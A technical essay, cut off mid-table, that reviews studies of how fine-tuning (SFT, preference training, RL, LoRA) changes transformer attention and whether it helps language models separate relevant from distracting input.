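# Whether fine-tuning helps a language model separate relevant from irrelevant input, and how it changes attention

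## How attention weighs input and what fine-tuning can change

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The first and much longer stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, answers in two sentences and stops.

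The input to a model usually contains more than the task needs. An email thread includes signatures and old replies, and a search tool may return ten passages, only one of which contains the answer. Relevance selection means using the input a task depends on and ignoring the rest. We judge it by the model's outputs. A model selects well if its answers depend on the relevant material and don't change when the other material does.

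Whether fine-tuning helps a model separate relevant from irrelevant input and how it changes attention are separate questions, even though attention looks much like selection. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model may select better with no visible change in attention if training has changed what happens to the material after a head reads it. Attention may also change a great deal without improving the answers. The arithmetic of attention helps explain why.

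### From tokens to attention weights

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, so each later layer works on the sum of the original vector and all earlier results. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation.

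The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Llama-2-7B, a model that recurs in this literature, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 in all. Each head has its own learned matrices, and from the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key encodes what kind the position offers, and the value is what the head will copy from it. The head then scores every earlier token $j$ against the current token $i$ and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

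$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

$d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they grow with dimension, and very large scores make the softmax's gradients very small. The sum runs only up to $i$ because a mask removes later tokens. The head's output at token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, multiplied by an output matrix $W_O$.

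These attention weights are not the weights that training alters. The model computes the $a_{ij}$ afresh for every input. Training alters the matrices.

Suppose an attention head reads from 100 tokens. One is relevant and scores 2, and the other 99 score 0. The relevant token gets $e^2/(e^2+99)$, or 7.4 divided by 106.4, which is about 7% of the attention. The 99 irrelevant tokens each get less than 1%, but together they get the other 93%. If training raises the relevant token's score to 6, its share rises to $e^6/(e^6+99)$, or about 80%.

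The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so lowering all 99 irrelevant scores by 4 would give the same 80%. Attending more to the relevant token is therefore the same change, for the softmax, as attending less to everything else. Longer inputs dilute attention because they add more irrelevant tokens to the 99 in the denominator.

### Where a weight update enters

After fine-tuning, the score becomes (leaving aside how the model encodes position)

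$$s'_{ij}=\frac{\big((W_Q+\Delta W_Q)\,x'_i\big)\cdot\big((W_K+\Delta W_K)\,x'_j\big)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

An update to the query or key matrix changes the score directly. The simplest possible update to the query matrix has rank one, meaning that it is the product of two vectors, $\Delta W_Q = b\,a^{\top}$. If nothing else changes, it adds

$$\frac{(a\cdot x_i)\,(b\cdot k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

to the score. Whenever the reading token has the feature $a$, every token whose key points along $b$ gains. To lift the relevant token from 2 to 6, the extra term has to come to 4 for that token and stay near 0 for the other 99. So training has to find a direction $b$ that the relevant token's key has and the others lack.

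The primes on $x'_i$ and $x'_j$ indicate that fine-tuning can also change a head's scores indirectly, through its inputs. Above the first layer, a head receives vectors that earlier layers have modified, so if training changed those layers, the scores change even where the head's own matrices are untouched. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows how earlier heads affect the queries and keys of later ones in small attention-only models.

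They also show that a head's query and key matrices determine where it reads from, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it moves. Training can therefore improve selection without changing attention. Suppose the relevant token keeps its 7%, but training alters the value matrix so that the other 99 tokens contribute almost nothing along the direction the answer depends on. The head's useful output now comes almost entirely from the relevant token, but a plot of its attention looks the same. A change in a later MLP could have much the same effect.

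Studies of trained models support the idea that the routes are distinct. *DeformAr* (2025) compared attention heads before and after fine-tuning for named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) in Arabic and English. The attention patterns shifted significantly, while the query, key and value matrices stayed relatively stable. Changes from earlier layers would explain this, but so would small matrix changes amplified by the softmax.

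Fine-tuning can work without updating the attention matrices. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) found that updating only the MLP layers worked about as well as updating every layer, while updating only the attention matrices worked clearly worse, even with the same number of trainable parameters. This held for supervised training and for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

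In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied RankLLaMA, a version of Llama-2-7B that scores how well a passage answers a search query. They put the original attention matrices back while leaving the trained MLPs in place. Restoring the attention updates in a block of middle layers, roughly 10 to 18, then recovered more than half of the ranking improvement that attention updates in all layers bring. This result and Thinking Machines' can both hold, despite the apparent conflict, because the experiments differed. Perlman and colleagues removed attention updates from a model that had learned with both attention and MLP updates, whereas Thinking Machines trained separate models from the start. A model trained through its MLPs alone may find another way to the same performance, while a model free to change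 its attention may come to rely on that change.

Performance can also change a lot while attention changes little. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained pairs of models on the same task, one with clean data and one with corrupted data. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, the accuracy of Qwen2-0.5B fell from 94% to 58%. Yet across the models and tasks in the study, the ranking of each head's most-attended tokens changed only marginally, so attention alone would not have revealed most of the loss in performance. The study compared fine-tuned models with each other, not with their base models, and wrong labels differ from distracting input.

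### The kinds of fine-tuning

Lambert divides the training that follows pretraining into three methods, and most laboratories use them in sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. At each position in the response, the update raises the probability of the example's token. The model learns the question-and-answer format during this stage.

Preference training works on whole responses instead of single tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model from before DPO began. An older method trains a separate reward model on human preferences and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, commonly with an algorithm called PPO.

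A reinforcement learning (RL) stage trains the model on rewards for its own responses. The PPO approach just described is one form of it. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on something a program can check, such as whether the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

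None of these objectives contains a term for attention. SFT is scored on the probability of the example's tokens, DPO on a preference between two texts, and an RL stage on a reward. Training changes attention only to the extent that doing so improves the score, and a correct answer usually scores the same whichever part of the input the model used to reach it.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) can carry out any of these methods while training fewer parameters. It freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it, so that the model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has low rank. The rank-one update above is the smallest case. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices. Later work often includes the MLPs, so a study that uses LoRA may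 or may not have trained the queries and keys.

Chat templates complicate any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. A chat template is the set of markers that label parts of a prompt as coming from the user or the assistant. The model processes these markers as ordinary tokens, and heads can attend to them. A base model has seen few or none of them, so including the template gives it unfamiliar tokens, but omitting the template takes away the format the fine-tuned model is used to. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) omitted the template and gave LLaMA base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same plain sentences from English science articles.

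### What counts as relevant

Relevance depends on both the text and the task. In a contract, the clause on delivery dates is relevant to a question about lateness but not to one about refunds. A token can also matter without having anything to do with the answer, such as the word "not" in an instruction or a line break that separates a question from the document it concerns.

A distractor is material in the input that is irrelevant to the task or misleading about it. Studies use the word, or others like it, for quite different things:

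- Irrelevant input has no bearing on the task. Perlman and colleagues set each relevant passage among passages drawn at random, and Gao and colleagues, as a control, put five random English words in front of a sentence. A model can often reject such material on topic alone.
- Misleading input pushes towards a wrong answer. *OI-Bench* (2026) inserts an instruction into a multiple-choice question as an extra option. Here the model has to recognise what the text is doing, since the option sits exactly where answers belong.
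- False but on-topic input looks just like the evidence the task calls for, except that it is wrong, such as a retrieved passage that gives the wrong year for the event in question.

When the input contains a false statement, the right response depends on what the user wants. Context grounding means answering from the supplied text rather than from memorized knowledge when the two conflict. A model that repeats a wrong year from the passage passes a test of context grounding but fails a test of factual accuracy, so training that improves one score could easily lower the other. Success at ignoring random passages is also weak evidence that a model will ignore planted instructions, because it can recognize random passages by topic alone, which doesn't help it detect planted instructions.

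### Comparing attention before and after training

The most direct measure is attention share, the fraction of a head's attention weight that falls on a chosen set of tokens. It requires someone to decide beforehand which tokens are relevant. Several other measures need no such decision:

- Entropy, $-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$, is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its weight evenly.
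- Cosine similarity treats the old and new attention patterns as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is lopsided, depending on which of the two comes first, and has no upper limit.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the average of the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. It runs from 0 to about 0.69 (in natural-log units). Gao and colleagues use the name for something slightly different, the mean of the KL divergences in the two directions, which has no ceiling, so their values are not on the same scale.

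The 100-token example shows what each measure can detect. In the table's middle column, the relevant token's score rises from 2 to 6, while in the last column it stays at 2 and one irrelevant token's score rises from 0 to 6.

| Measure | Before training | Relevant token raised to 6 | Irrelevant token raised to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention share of the relevant token | 7% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Entropy | 4.53 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
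| Cosine similarity to the original | 1 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original | 0 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Entropy is nearly the same whether training has fixed the head or ruined it. Cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence show a large change in both cases, but not whether it is an improvement. Only attention share distinguishes the two cases, and it depends on having labelled the right token.

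*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen et al., 2026) uses KL divergence to measure how much each head's attention changed in four models fine-tuned on sentiment, translation and question answering. The averages ranged from about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. The size of the change was a poor guide to its importance, since the layers whose attention changed most did not hold most of the components the task depended on.

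Gao and colleagues measured how much attention diverged between two releases of Vicuna, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, that differed only in small details of training. They counted a change as large only if it exceeded that divergence, and more studies would benefit from such a baseline. Of the instruction-tuned models they tested at two sizes, only the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna differed from its base model by more than this on plain sentences. However, they averaged over the heads in each layer first, so a rise in one head and a fall in another could cancel out.

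### The attention sink

Attention sinks in trained transformers can make all of these measures unreliable. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention whatever its content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often takes the largest weight in 98% of heads. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens, so meaning cannot be the cause.

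A common explanation is that softmax makes the attention weights sum to one. When nothing in the input is useful to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and putting it on a token with little content does no harm.

Add a sink to the worked example, a first token that scores 8. It takes about 97% of the attention before training and 86% after. The relevant token now goes from 0.2% to 12%, and most of the improvement has vanished from view, though the other 100 tokens stand to one another exactly as they did. Perlman and colleagues deal with this by leaving the sink out and dividing by what remains. Call the first token number 0. Since each token's attention weights sum to one, token $i$ has $1-a_{i0}$ left over once the sink has taken its part. Now take a set $F$ of token pairs with some feature in common (say, a document token attending to a query token), leaving out pairs that attend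 to the sink. Their measure for a head is the fraction of the leftover attention that falls on $F$:

$$\frac{\sum_{F}a_{ij}}{\sum_i\,(1-a_{i0})}$$

Applied to the example, the correction gives back the 7% and the 80%.

The correction was enough for RankLLaMA because the first token was its only sink, but it may not be enough for other models. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and describes further sinks that form in the middle layers, just as the first one weakens. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting components, but each of these is missing from at least one other model that still has a sink. Some architectures reportedly have little or no sink. Researchers therefore have to look for the sinks in each model, preferably both before and after fine-tuning, which could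 move them.

### Three views

Measurements of this kind can look like good or bad news for selection depending on when someone takes them. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA to turn sentences into vectors. After about 100 steps, the final token's attention had moved from the words of the prompt to "man", "driving" and "car", the words that carried the example sentence's meaning. With much longer training it spread out again, and performance fell. Researchers who set out to explain what fine-tuning does to selection lean towards one of three views:

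- Fine-tuning sharpens selection, by moving attention towards the tokens a task needs and away from the rest.
- Fine-tuning strengthens selection that is already present, because pretraining built the machinery and later training mostly makes it stronger or brings it into use more often.
- Fine-tuning can weaken or misdirect selection, since it reinforces whatever happened to earn a good score in training, including reliance on the wrong parts of the input.

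## The view that fine-tuning turns attention towards relevant input

One argument for this view is that when a model gives a wrong answer because its attention heads attend to the wrong tokens, raising the scores of the right tokens lowers the loss, so gradient descent will push in that direction. Theoretical work on token selection studies when an update can single out those tokens. Supporters can also point to measurements showing that attention to task-relevant tokens rose after fine-tuning, in small text classifiers in 2019 and 2020, and in a search model and models that reason about images in 2026.

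An increase in attention after fine-tuning supports this view only if the task depends on the tokens that receive more attention, and if the increase contributes to the better answers. The studies differ considerably in how well they show either of these.

### Early evidence from BERT

For some years, researchers usually fine-tuned BERT, which Google released in 2018. Unlike Llama, BERT has no mask, so every token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its input begins with a summary token, and a separator token marks the end of each sentence. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a small output layer that reads the summary token's final vector, then train the whole model on labelled examples.

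Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on seven language tasks and used cosine similarity to compare each head's attention before and after. The last two layers changed most on every task except detecting duplicate questions on the website Quora. Fine-tuning raised the scores by 35.9 points on average, and the researchers concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind the gain.

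A change in cosine similarity could reflect either improvement or damage, so that conclusion needs more evidence. Kovaleva and colleagues also checked which words gained attention. After fine-tuning on three tasks that compare two sentences, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects. After fine-tuning to judge whether a sentence answers a question, some attended more to negation words. One would hope to see these kinds of words gain attention, but their weights were negligible beside those on the summary and separator tokens. That comparison may understate the change, because those two tokens behave much like attention sinks.

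Two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth, fit the view better. The models trained on sentence similarity and on entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) both relied on these heads, which gave high weight to words that appear in both sentences. Word-by-word comparison is a sensible strategy for these tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues identified this pattern by inspecting attention maps for a random set of inputs, and found no similarly clear explanation for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

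Some of the attention in the fine-tuned models lowered their scores. Heads were disabled by replacing their attention weights with uniform ones, so that every token received the same attention. On every task, disabling certain heads raised the score, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Disabling the entire first layer in the same way raised accuracy on entailment by 3.2 points. The entailment validation set has fewer than 300 sentence pairs, so this is about nine more correct answers, but it's hard to reconcile with the idea that training had tuned every head to the task.

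*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visualization tool that traces attention backwards from the summary token in the last layer. The tool links two tokens when any head's weight between them exceeds a threshold, then repeats this for the layer before. One task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they did not, the fine-tuned model attended to the words that set them apart. In a pair about the racehorse Funny Cide, the words "looking to" in the second sentence attended to "solid chance to" in the first, which is where the two differ. Before fine-tuning, BERT attended only to nearby words from the same position, and its summary token favoured phrases that both sentences share, such as the horse's name.

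Fine-tuning for entailment and question answering had similar effects. Before fine-tuning, BERT tended to focus on nouns. The entailment model focused more on verbs and prepositions, which express how the nouns relate. In the question-answering model, words in the answer were linked to question words such as "what year", sometimes through several layers.

But these are single examples, and DeRose and colleagues acknowledge that the tool gives users little help in choosing or summarizing them. They also asked seven crowdsourced participants to try the tool, and all seven thought the fine-tuned model attended better to task-relevant details. However, the display shows the two models in different colours, so the comparison was not blind.

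Fine-tuning can broaden attention, although better selection might be expected to narrow it. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The entropy of the summary token's attention rose sharply in the last three layers, which means that it spread over more tokens. A single misplaced word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so nearly the whole sentence is relevant to this task. RoBERTa's pretraining also includes no task that requires the summary token to summarize the sentence.

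When Mosbach and colleagues trained the same model to classify from the average of all its token vectors, the entropy barely changed, and in the last layer it fell slightly. The average includes every word, so no single token's vector has to combine information from all the others. How much attention changes therefore depends on how the model's output is read as well as on the task. Entropy does not show which tokens gained attention, and it would also rise if attention to a sink fell. The result is thus better evidence against equating selection with narrow attention than for any particular account of where the attention went.

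### A model trained to judge relevance

Search ranking is a good test of the view because the model learns to judge relevance. The study of RankLLaMA by Perlman and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence so far. The model's rank-32 LoRA updates cover both the attention matrices and the MLPs in every layer.

The test used 50 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. For each query, the model had to rank one relevant passage among 99 others drawn at random. The main measure of success was NDCG, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant passages near the top. With only one relevant passage, at rank $r$, it reduces to

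$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Under NDCG, a relevant passage scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. Average NDCG over the 50 queries rose from 0.199 in the base model to 0.911 in the fine-tuned one. A random ordering of 100 passages would average about 0.21, so the base model was ranking at chance. An average of 0.911 means the fine-tuned model put the relevant passage first for at least 38 queries, because any lower position reduces a query's score by at least 0.37.

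Llama-2 may have been able to tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones even though it performed at chance. It had not been trained to express relevance as a score, and part of the fine-tuned model's gain may come just from learning to do so.

Perlman and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation to find where the attention updates mattered, leaving the trained MLPs in place throughout. A keep ablation applies the attention updates to one part of the network and restores the original attention matrices everywhere else, which tests whether the updates in that part are enough for good performance. An omit ablation restores the original matrices in one part only, which tests whether the model can do without the updates there. Both restore the original matrices instead of setting them to zero, so they measure the effect of fine-tuning a part rather than the effect of destroying it.

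They did this for single heads, single layers and windows of six consecutive layers. A single head rarely changes the relevant passage's rank, so for heads they used the score margin, which is the average gap between the relevant passage's score and the other passages' scores. Because there are 1,024 heads to test, they also cut the candidates for each query from 100 to 10.

Both kinds of ablation suggested that layers 10 to 18 were important. Omitting the updates to layers 13 to 18 caused the largest fall in NDCG of any window. Updates in this region recovered more than half of the full gain in NDCG over the base model (more than 0.4 of 0.712). Layer 29, far from this region, also stood out. Several heads in layers 19 to 32 did slightly better with their original matrices, similar to the harmful heads in BERT.

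Some of the 0.4 improvement may come from the MLP updates, because Perlman and colleagues measured it from the base model, which lacks them. They give no score for the MLP updates alone. If those updates alone reached an NDCG of 0.4, a window that brought the model to 0.6 would account for about 40% of what attention adds, rather than more than half. Restricting the updates to a single layer gave roughly the same improvement for almost any layer, as one would expect if the MLPs supplied much of it. The omit ablations don't have this problem, because they start from the fully fine-tuned model.

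The researchers then measured what the heads attended to, using their share of non-sink attention. They chose features from classical search methods, which score a passage higher if it contains the query's words, especially uncommon ones. The table shows the correlation, across six-layer windows, between the change in attention to each feature and the effect of keeping or omitting the updates in that window. A negative correlation for omitting updates supports the view, because removing a useful update lowers performance.

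| Attention feature | Change after fine-tuning | Correlation with effect of keeping | Correlation with effect of omitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| From passage words to query words | Rose in layers 8 to 22 | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| To rare words | Rose in layers 8 to 19, fell from layer 20 | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Between identical words | Mostly fell, especially from layer 11 | 0.37 | −0.63 |

The first row shows the clearest result. The query comes before the passage, so passage tokens can attend to the query, but query tokens cannot attend to the passage. After fine-tuning, passage tokens attended more to the query in a band of layers that includes those identified in the ablations. It would be hard for a model to judge whether a passage answers a query without combining information from both.

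The term "rare" is used loosely in the second row, where the threshold is at about the 180th most frequent word in the collection. The measure therefore covers nearly everything except words like "the" and "of". The rise is a shift towards words that carry content, which is still what the view predicts.

Shared words are among the oldest signs of relevance, but the fall in attention between identical words may not count against this view. The measure counts a token that attends to itself as a match, and many heads score highly for that reason alone. If a head stopped attending to its own token and turned to the query, its score would fall. The measure also misses synonyms. When Perlman and colleagues counted only passage words attending to the same word in the query, the correlations strengthened to 0.92 for keeping and −0.92 for omitting. Matching words therefore do seem to matter when the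 match is between passage and query.

A second version of RankLLaMA, trained on whole documents instead of passages, showed a similar pattern. The critical layers were roughly 7 to 16, and keeping the updates in those layers recovered over 70% of the gain. Attention from document to query again rose in those layers, though the other features behaved less consistently.

### From correlation to mechanism

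Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational. Their ablations intervene on the model and show that attention updates in the middle layers contribute to ranking. Their attention measurements show that heads in much the same layers attend more to the query and to content words. But the study doesn't change where the heads attend while holding everything else fixed, so this increased attention may or may not explain why the updates contribute to ranking.

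The changes in where the model attends may not explain the changes in its performance. Restoring a layer's original attention matrices undoes any change in what its heads copy, as well as in where they read from. The trained MLPs in earlier layers may also cause part of the change in attention patterns. Layer 29 mattered a great deal for performance, but attention to rare words fell there and attention to the query had stopped rising several layers earlier, so these two features don't capture what the update to that layer contributes.

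The correlations, including the one of 0.92, are also weaker evidence than they seem. A network of 32 layers has only 27 windows of six consecutive layers, and neighbouring windows share five of their six layers. Two quantities that both peak in the middle of the network will correlate strongly across such windows, whether or not one causes the other. With windows of three or four layers, the correlation for rare words drops to about 0.8, which is still high, but those windows overlap too.

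The test was easy because the model could reject most of the random passages on topic alone. In practice, a reranker receives passages that a first search has already selected, and many of them share the query's words without answering it. The researchers reasonably used random passages to compare ablations, but the layers that matter for telling topics apart may not be those that matter for telling a correct answer from a similar passage that doesn't answer the query.

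They also measured attention only on relevant pairs (1,000 of them), so the results don't show whether passage words attend to the query just as much when the passage is irrelevant. If they do, the model has learned to compare the query with any passage, and it must separate relevant passages from irrelevant ones in a later step. That comparison would still be useful for the task, but attention would not be picking out relevant input.

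### Recognizing the instruction in a prompt

A chat model has a different selection problem, because a prompt might contain both an instruction ("fix the grammar") and a long text to apply it to. Both matter, but the instruction should govern the whole response, while each part of the text usually matters for only a few words of it. In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied whether instruction tuning, which is SFT on prompts and responses, teaches this difference. They compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Vicuna.

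Their method measures influence on the output and not attention. For each token $n$ in the prompt and each token $m$ in the response, they estimated how much the probability of $m$ would fall without $n$, using the gradient so as not to run the model again for every missing token. They rescaled the results so that the most influential prompt token for each response token scores 10, and set scores of 7 or less to zero. The "importance density" of a prompt token then combines its scores $S_{n,m}$ over the response:

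$$a_n=\frac{\sum_m S_{n,m}}{\left(\sum_m S_{n,m}^4\right)^{1/4}}$$

A prompt token that scores 10 for one word of the response and zero for the rest gets a density of 1, while one that scores 10 for sixteen words gets 8. The measure therefore gives higher values to prompt tokens that keep influencing the response. A further normalization makes densities comparable across prompts.

On three sets of test prompts, instruction words had higher density in Vicuna than in LLaMA. The averages were 1.13 against 0.94 on Self-Instruct, 1.56 against 1.27 on LIMA and 1.34 against 1.18 on MT-Bench, increases of 14% to 23%. Density was also higher when Vicuna followed the instruction, averaging 1.46 on MT-Bench against 0.93 when it did not. This comparison relied on the researchers' hand labels of whether Vicuna's responses were helpful.

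A weakness of the comparison is that each model was scored on its own responses. LLaMA often fails to carry out the instruction, and a response that strays from it will depend on it less almost by definition. The figures show that Vicuna's responses depend more steadily on the instruction, but not whether Vicuna would use the prompt differently from LLaMA if both models had to produce the same words.

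Wu and colleagues also report cases where density does not match instruction following. When asked whether job creation or technological progress matters more, Vicuna repeated the question in several variations. The instruction words scored highly throughout because the model was copying them. In another case, Vicuna rewrote a wordy sentence acceptably, but the verb "rewrite" had little influence. The influential words were "The sentence you", at the start of the prompt, and the labels for input and output. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model relied on ordinary language modelling here and had not identified the instruction.

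To see how attention changed, the study examined each head's query and key matrices. It listed pairs of related words that the two matrices respond to, then counted how often the list gained pairs containing a given verb after instruction tuning. It did this for 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", and for 3,000 frequent verbs as a control. In the first eight layers, 66% of the heads that changed gained pairs for a typical instruction verb, compared with 50% for a typical control verb, the share expected if gains and losses were equally likely. For Mistral and its instruction-tuned version, the figures in the same layers were 69% and 53%. In later layers, neither model family showed a statistically significant difference between the two sets of verbs.

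So instruction tuning changes the early attention matrices in a way related to instruction verbs. But the analysis multiplies these matrices by the vectors of isolated words, rather than running the heads on a prompt, where they would receive vectors from earlier layers. This approximation is best in the lowest layers, which may be one reason the effect appears only there. Perlman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that instruction tuning makes models attend preferentially to instruction tokens, which is more than it measured. How closely attention weight matches influence on the output is a separate question.

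### Looking at the image while reasoning

All the evidence so far comes from training on labelled or example outputs. An RL stage is a harder test for the view, because a reward for the final answer gives no direct guidance on what to look at. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, studied vision-language models, which turn an image into a sequence of tokens and process them along with the text. They compared the starting model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), the same model after SFT, and the SFT model after RL with checkable rewards. Three groups of developers, each with its own training recipe, had published suitable models for every stage.

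Although the three recipes used different data, in all of them the tokens of the model's written reasoning attended more to the image after RL than after SFT. The increase was in the middle and late layers, and attention in the early layers hardly changed.

However, the measure averages over all image tokens, so it shows that the models attended more to the picture as a whole, but not whether they attended to the right part of it, such as the one angle that a geometry problem depends on. Each model also wrote its own reasoning. If RL changed the length of that reasoning, it also changed how many text tokens share attention with the image, and this alone could change the average.

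Attending more to the image did not reliably help models use it better. The researchers tested vision, alignment and reasoning separately. The vision score counts questions that a model answers correctly with the image but wrongly with a black rectangle in its place. The alignment score counts mathematical questions that the model answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. The reasoning score is accuracy on mathematics problems without images.

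| Training recipe | Vision, SFT to RL | Alignment, SFT to RL | Reasoning, SFT to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 to 42 | 55 to 61 | 78 to 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 to 50 | 46 to 54 | 60 to 62 |
| Revisual | 40 to 35 | 56 to 59 | 81 to 88 |

Attention to the image increased and alignment improved in all three recipes, but the vision score fell in two of them. The extra attention may therefore help the model connect visual information with its reasoning without improving its vision. This benefit is smaller than the view implies, though it may be the one that matters for many problems.

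Li and colleagues also tested whether the changes in the middle and late layers produce the gains. They copied those layers from each RL model into its SFT predecessor, without further training. Alignment scores rose by 3 to 5 points and reasoning scores by 1 to 4, while the vision score fell in two recipes and rose slightly in the third. This is fairly good evidence that changes to these layers produce some of the gains from RL.

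Their second test is less convincing. They repeated the RL stage of one recipe with a third of the layers frozen, and concluded that freezing the late layers eliminates the improvement. But by their own figures, alignment rose from 21 to 29 with ordinary RL and still reached 27 with the late layers frozen. Reasoning rose from 26 to 34 either way. The largest loss came from freezing the middle layers, which cut the vision score from 33 to 25 but left alignment at 29 and raised reasoning to 38. Both tests also treat each layer as a unit, MLP included, so even the successful one can't show whether the gains came from attending more to the image or from how the MLPs then processed the information. All the models belong to the Qwen family, so RL may affect attention differently in others.

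## The view that fine-tuning strengthens selection the model already had

A language model has to pick out relevant text during pretraining. For example, predicting the next word of a court report may require a name from several pages back, and finding the right one lowers the model's loss. On this view, pretraining builds the attention heads that find relevant text, and fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly or how often those heads act.

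In the 100-token example, the relevant token already scores 2 and the others score 0, so the head's query must point towards something that only the relevant token's key has. Training could strengthen this selection by making the query three times as long without changing its direction. That would raise the relevant token's score to 6 and leave the others at 0.

A longer query doesn't always help. If a head scores every token 0, lengthening the query changes nothing, and if the head gives the wrong token the highest score, that token gets even more of the attention. Suppose a distractor scores 2.5 and the relevant token scores 2, which gives them 10% and 6% of the attention. Tripling the query's length raises the distractor's share to 78% and the relevant token's to only 17%.

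To support this view, researchers have to find the attention heads that do a task before fine-tuning and check that the fine-tuned model relies on the same ones. They also have to show that the improvement comes through those heads, which is harder.

### Keeping track of objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave models a sentence describing seven objects, each in a box labelled with a random letter. The prompt then names one box, and the model has to supply the object in it. The other six objects are fairly demanding distractors because the text about them has the same form and topic as the relevant text. The sentence gives each object before its box, but the prompt gives the box first, so the model can't just find a matching string of words and continue it.

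When asked which of seven objects was in a box, LLaMA-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on conversations, did about as well. Two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without it), reached 82%. Arithmetic problems don't involve objects in boxes, so these models probably improved at something more general than this task.

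To find LLaMA's circuit, the researchers used a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component passes to another. They took the replacement values from a prompt with different boxes and objects, and kept the connections whose replacement did most to lower the probability of the right answer. They began with the heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. After pruning, the circuit had 72 heads (counting a head again if it works at more than one token), which work in four steps:

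1. Five heads gather information about the relevant part of the sentence at the place where the box's label first appears.
2. Twenty heads pass it to the label in the question, where it represents the position of the object.
3. Seven heads carry that position to the last token of the prompt.
4. Forty heads use the position in their queries, attend to the object there and copy it to the output.

The model finds the object mainly by its place in the list. When the researchers replaced the position signal with one from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model tended to name the third object in the original prompt.

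They then tested whether the fine-tuned models use the same circuit by keeping the circuit's heads working and replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average. They also searched for Goat's circuit from scratch, found one with 175 heads, and tried it in all four models.

| Model | Whole model | LLaMA's 72 heads only | Goat's 175 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
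| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
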